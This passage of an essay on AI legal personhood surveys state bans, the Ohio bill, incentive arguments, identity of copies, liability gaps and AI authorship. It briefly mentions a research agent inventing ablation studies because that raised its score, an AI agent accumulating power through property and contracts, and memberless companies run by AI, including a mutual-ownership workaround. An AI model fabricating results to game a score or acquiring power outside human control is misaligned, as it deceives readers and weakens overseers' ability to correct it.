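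Electronic persons also looked unnecessary because the Parliament's list of options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, either of which could pay victims without making a robot a person. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's new product liability rules instead treat the developer as a manufacturer.

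### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho passed the first US law against AI personhood in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, though AI was not the law's main target. Liebman reports that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and brothels staffed by robots. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022), AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The law also preserves the status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before 1 July 2022, the day it took effect according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

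The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024, forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting AI legal personhood or recognising it as a legal person. The ban also covers ten other categories, including weather, plants and astronomical objects. The law defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual. It does not specify whether recognising only one of those rights, such as a right to hold a bank account, would break the law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, challenges the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

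AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022 and laws in four of them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. North Dakota probably shouldn't be among the four. Its bill began as a ban that would have covered even corporations, but Liebman points out that legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law passed both chambers by large majorities in April 2026. AI Law Wiki (2026) describes it as excluding AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". If that is all it does, it still allows a legal status for AI modelled on that of companies.

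The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes further, because it would also assign responsibility for what AI systems do. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from legal personhood, marriage, owning property and serving as a company's officer, director or manager. An AI system could not be liable for anything. Responsibility for harm would fall on "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", and owners would include anyone who deploys or operates the system. Developers would be liable only for negligence or a defect.

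In the wrong-dose case, this wording could make the university responsible even if it had supervised the agent carefully. But another clause treats inadequate supervision as possible negligence, which would hardly be necessary if operators were always liable. A court would have to decide how to reconcile the two.

The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts should hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page shows the bill in committee with no vote, and The Regulatory Review listed it as pending in June 2026. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the two-year session ends around the new year.

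These laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose. Their main effect, according to AI Frontiers, is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood when deciding cases. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws settle the question permanently, because none of them expires. It suggests a ten-year limit for Oklahoma's bill, which passed the state's House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own laws, but an expiry date would make legislators reconsider a fast-changing subject while the ban still applied.

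### The case for personhood

The best argument for AI personhood is about incentives, and it doesn't require AI to be conscious. AI Frontiers presents this argument, drawing on work by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. An AI agent with its own goals needs money and computing power to pursue them. If it could own these things, a court could take them away, which would give the agent a reason to obey the law and keep its contracts. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* mentions a pilot project in which researchers rewarded Claude by donating to a charity it chose. An AI system that could hold money itself would depend less on researchers to honour such deals.

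The argument is weaker for research agents. A fine would not have stopped the agent in the wrong-dose case from misreading a decimal point. A penalty seems more likely to deter Jr. AI Scientist from inventing ablation studies, because inventing them raised the system's score. But its developers could change how they scored it, which would be quicker than a lawsuit. Legal incentives would matter more for an agent whose goals its developers could no longer adjust, though AI Frontiers acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such an agent would respond to them.

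*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* predicts that some people will want to marry robots, leave them money or free them from service, and that courts will struggle to fit these wishes into laws that treat robots as objects. The paper still recommends treating today's systems as objects, because making them persons now would create more contradictions than it removed. For some future systems, it tentatively prefers legal identity to company-style personhood, arguing that the remedy for slavery was to free the slaves, not to create companies with controlling interests in them.

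Giving AI systems legal identity would require somebody to decide which systems qualify. The paper suggests that a system that was sentient and able to act on moral reasons would have a strong claim, but leaves the tests to legislatures and courts. Legal identity would also complicate safety recalls. If a developer found a serious fault in such a system, the developer could perhaps pause it without violating its right to exist, but could not simply treat it like a faulty car.

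### Which copy would be the person?

A court needs to know that the defendant is the one who signed the contract or caused the harm. This is hard to establish for software that people can copy, update and combine. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* asks which copy would be the person if a model ran in many places at once, whether retraining would create a new person, and whose obligations would survive if two systems merged.

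Suppose 300 laboratories use the agent from the wrong-dose case. If the underlying model is the person, all 300 copies share its debts, and an error in one laboratory could bankrupt the agent that the other 299 rely on. If each running copy is a person, the one that misread the dose may have shut down minutes after finishing the table, well before the child's family could sue. If each version is a person, the developer could end that person's existence by releasing an update, and a large claim against the version would give the developer a reason to do so.

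Companies also change and merge, but the law has rules for this. When one company absorbs another, it normally takes on the other's debts. Company-style personhood could handle changes to AI systems in the same way, because the founders of the new entity can stipulate what it is responsible for, such as every copy of the AI system and all later versions. The disadvantage is that the AI system would not itself be the legal person. It would have no right to control the entity created in its name, and human directors would decide what that entity signed.

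The law cannot stipulate a legal identity, because legal identity is supposed to recognise a being that already exists. If a model's computation is spread across servers in several countries, it is unclear what that being is.

### A person with no money

The strongest case against AI personhood is that developers could use it to avoid liability. If a court ordered an AI person to pay a victim's family $2 million and the AI owned only $50,000, the family could collect no more than $50,000. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* warns that this could protect developers from the cost of their mistakes and weaken their incentive to make AI safe. It adds that AI companies can already create subsidiaries, so a fictional person for each AI system might add little of use.

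How serious this danger is depends on whether the AI's liability would replace the developer's or add to it. Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, although the victim can sue the employee too. A legislature could apply the same rule to developers, so that victims kept every claim they have now. But victims would gain little from being able to sue the AI too unless it had money of its own. Insurance could provide that money, but legislators could require developers or operators to buy it without making the AI a person, just as car owners must insure their cars.

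Companies can already try to avoid liability through subsidiaries. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would let victims pursue a parent company that had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary, used a corporate structure to deflect liability, or controlled decisions about risk while using layers of companies to protect itself.

Wider rights would bring further dangers. AI Frontiers notes that a company could create vast numbers of digital voters, and that an AI agent could use property and contracts to accumulate power. Legislators could avoid the first danger by not letting AI systems vote, but the accumulation of power is harder to prevent, because the argument from incentives works only if the agent owns something it can lose.

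### A company with no human members

An AI system might be able to act in law without being made a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern described one possible way to do this in the 2010s. A founder sets up a limited liability company, a type of US company whose members can largely write their own rules. The founding agreement commits the company to follow an AI system's decisions. The founder then leaves, and the company has no human members.

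When an AI system makes a company's decisions, the company is a legal person and can hold a bank account, sign contracts and be a defendant in court, while the AI system is still legally an object. Some state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and one suggested way around this is to have two such companies own each other. It is uncertain whether courts would accept these arrangements.

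The laws against AI personhood do not clearly prevent this. AI Frontiers points out that they don't address whether something that is not a person can run a corporation. According to Liebman, Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. Ohio's bill would settle the question by voiding any appointment of an AI system as a manager.

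Such a company has no parent company with more money, so its victims could be worse off than those of an ordinary subsidiary. If the company published research, readers who questioned a dose in a paper might have nobody to write to except the AI.

### An insured AI author

Suppose a legislature overcame these difficulties and made the agent in the wrong-dose case a legal person. A public register records which copies and versions belong to it, and the agent carries $5 million of insurance. The laboratory wants to list it as an author.

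If the agent were a legal person, COPE's objection that AI tools are not legal entities would no longer apply. The agent could sign a declaration of interests and a licence, although after Thaler's case it would have no US copyright to license in paragraphs that no human wrote. The child's family could sue it, and the insurer could pay damages up to the limit of the policy.

Legal personhood would make it easier for an AI system to meet ICMJE's fourth criterion, the agreement to be accountable, because a registered agent could make an enforceable promise to preserve its logs and help investigate errors. If it had its own money, it would have something to lose by breaking the promise. Insurance would weaken that incentive because the insurer would pay for covered losses. The insurer might then raise the premium, but if the laboratory or the developer paid it, they would bear the increase instead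 of the agent.

Registering an AI agent as a legal person would not improve its understanding. An agent that could not explain why it wrote 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 would still be unable to explain it afterwards. A more capable agent might be able to explain it without being a legal person.

Legal personhood might give the agent the right to refuse authorship, which ChatGPT did not have when Zhavoronkov ignored its objections. But the right would do little to protect the agent if it agreed to whatever its operator's instructions suggested. If its personhood worked like a company's, human representatives would approve the manuscript on its behalf, and their approval would not show that the agent agreed with it.

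Answerability would be the hardest obstacle to remove. The pharmacist who questions the dose wants to know how the error got into the table and whether other doses are wrong too, and she would learn neither from an insurance payment. The agent might be able to tell her, and the law might even require it to reply, but scientists also need to be able to criticise an author for a poor answer and trust that the criticism will matter. A ban on future papers would mean little to an agent that did not care about publishing, or whose operator could register a slightly different system the next day.

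### An AI author without legal personhood

A journal could name an AI system as an author without any change in the system's legal status. Journals decide whom to list as authors, and some have already listed ChatGPT or the fictitious researcher Camille Noûs.

The state bans would not obviously prevent this either. Utah's *Legal Personhood* restricts public bodies, which do not include private journals. Ohio's bill would stop an AI system from owning the copyright in a paper but contains nothing about bylines.

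The journal would still need people to sign the licence and declare the developer's interests. It would also need a human who had agreed to investigate errors, because the editors could not compel the AI to reply.
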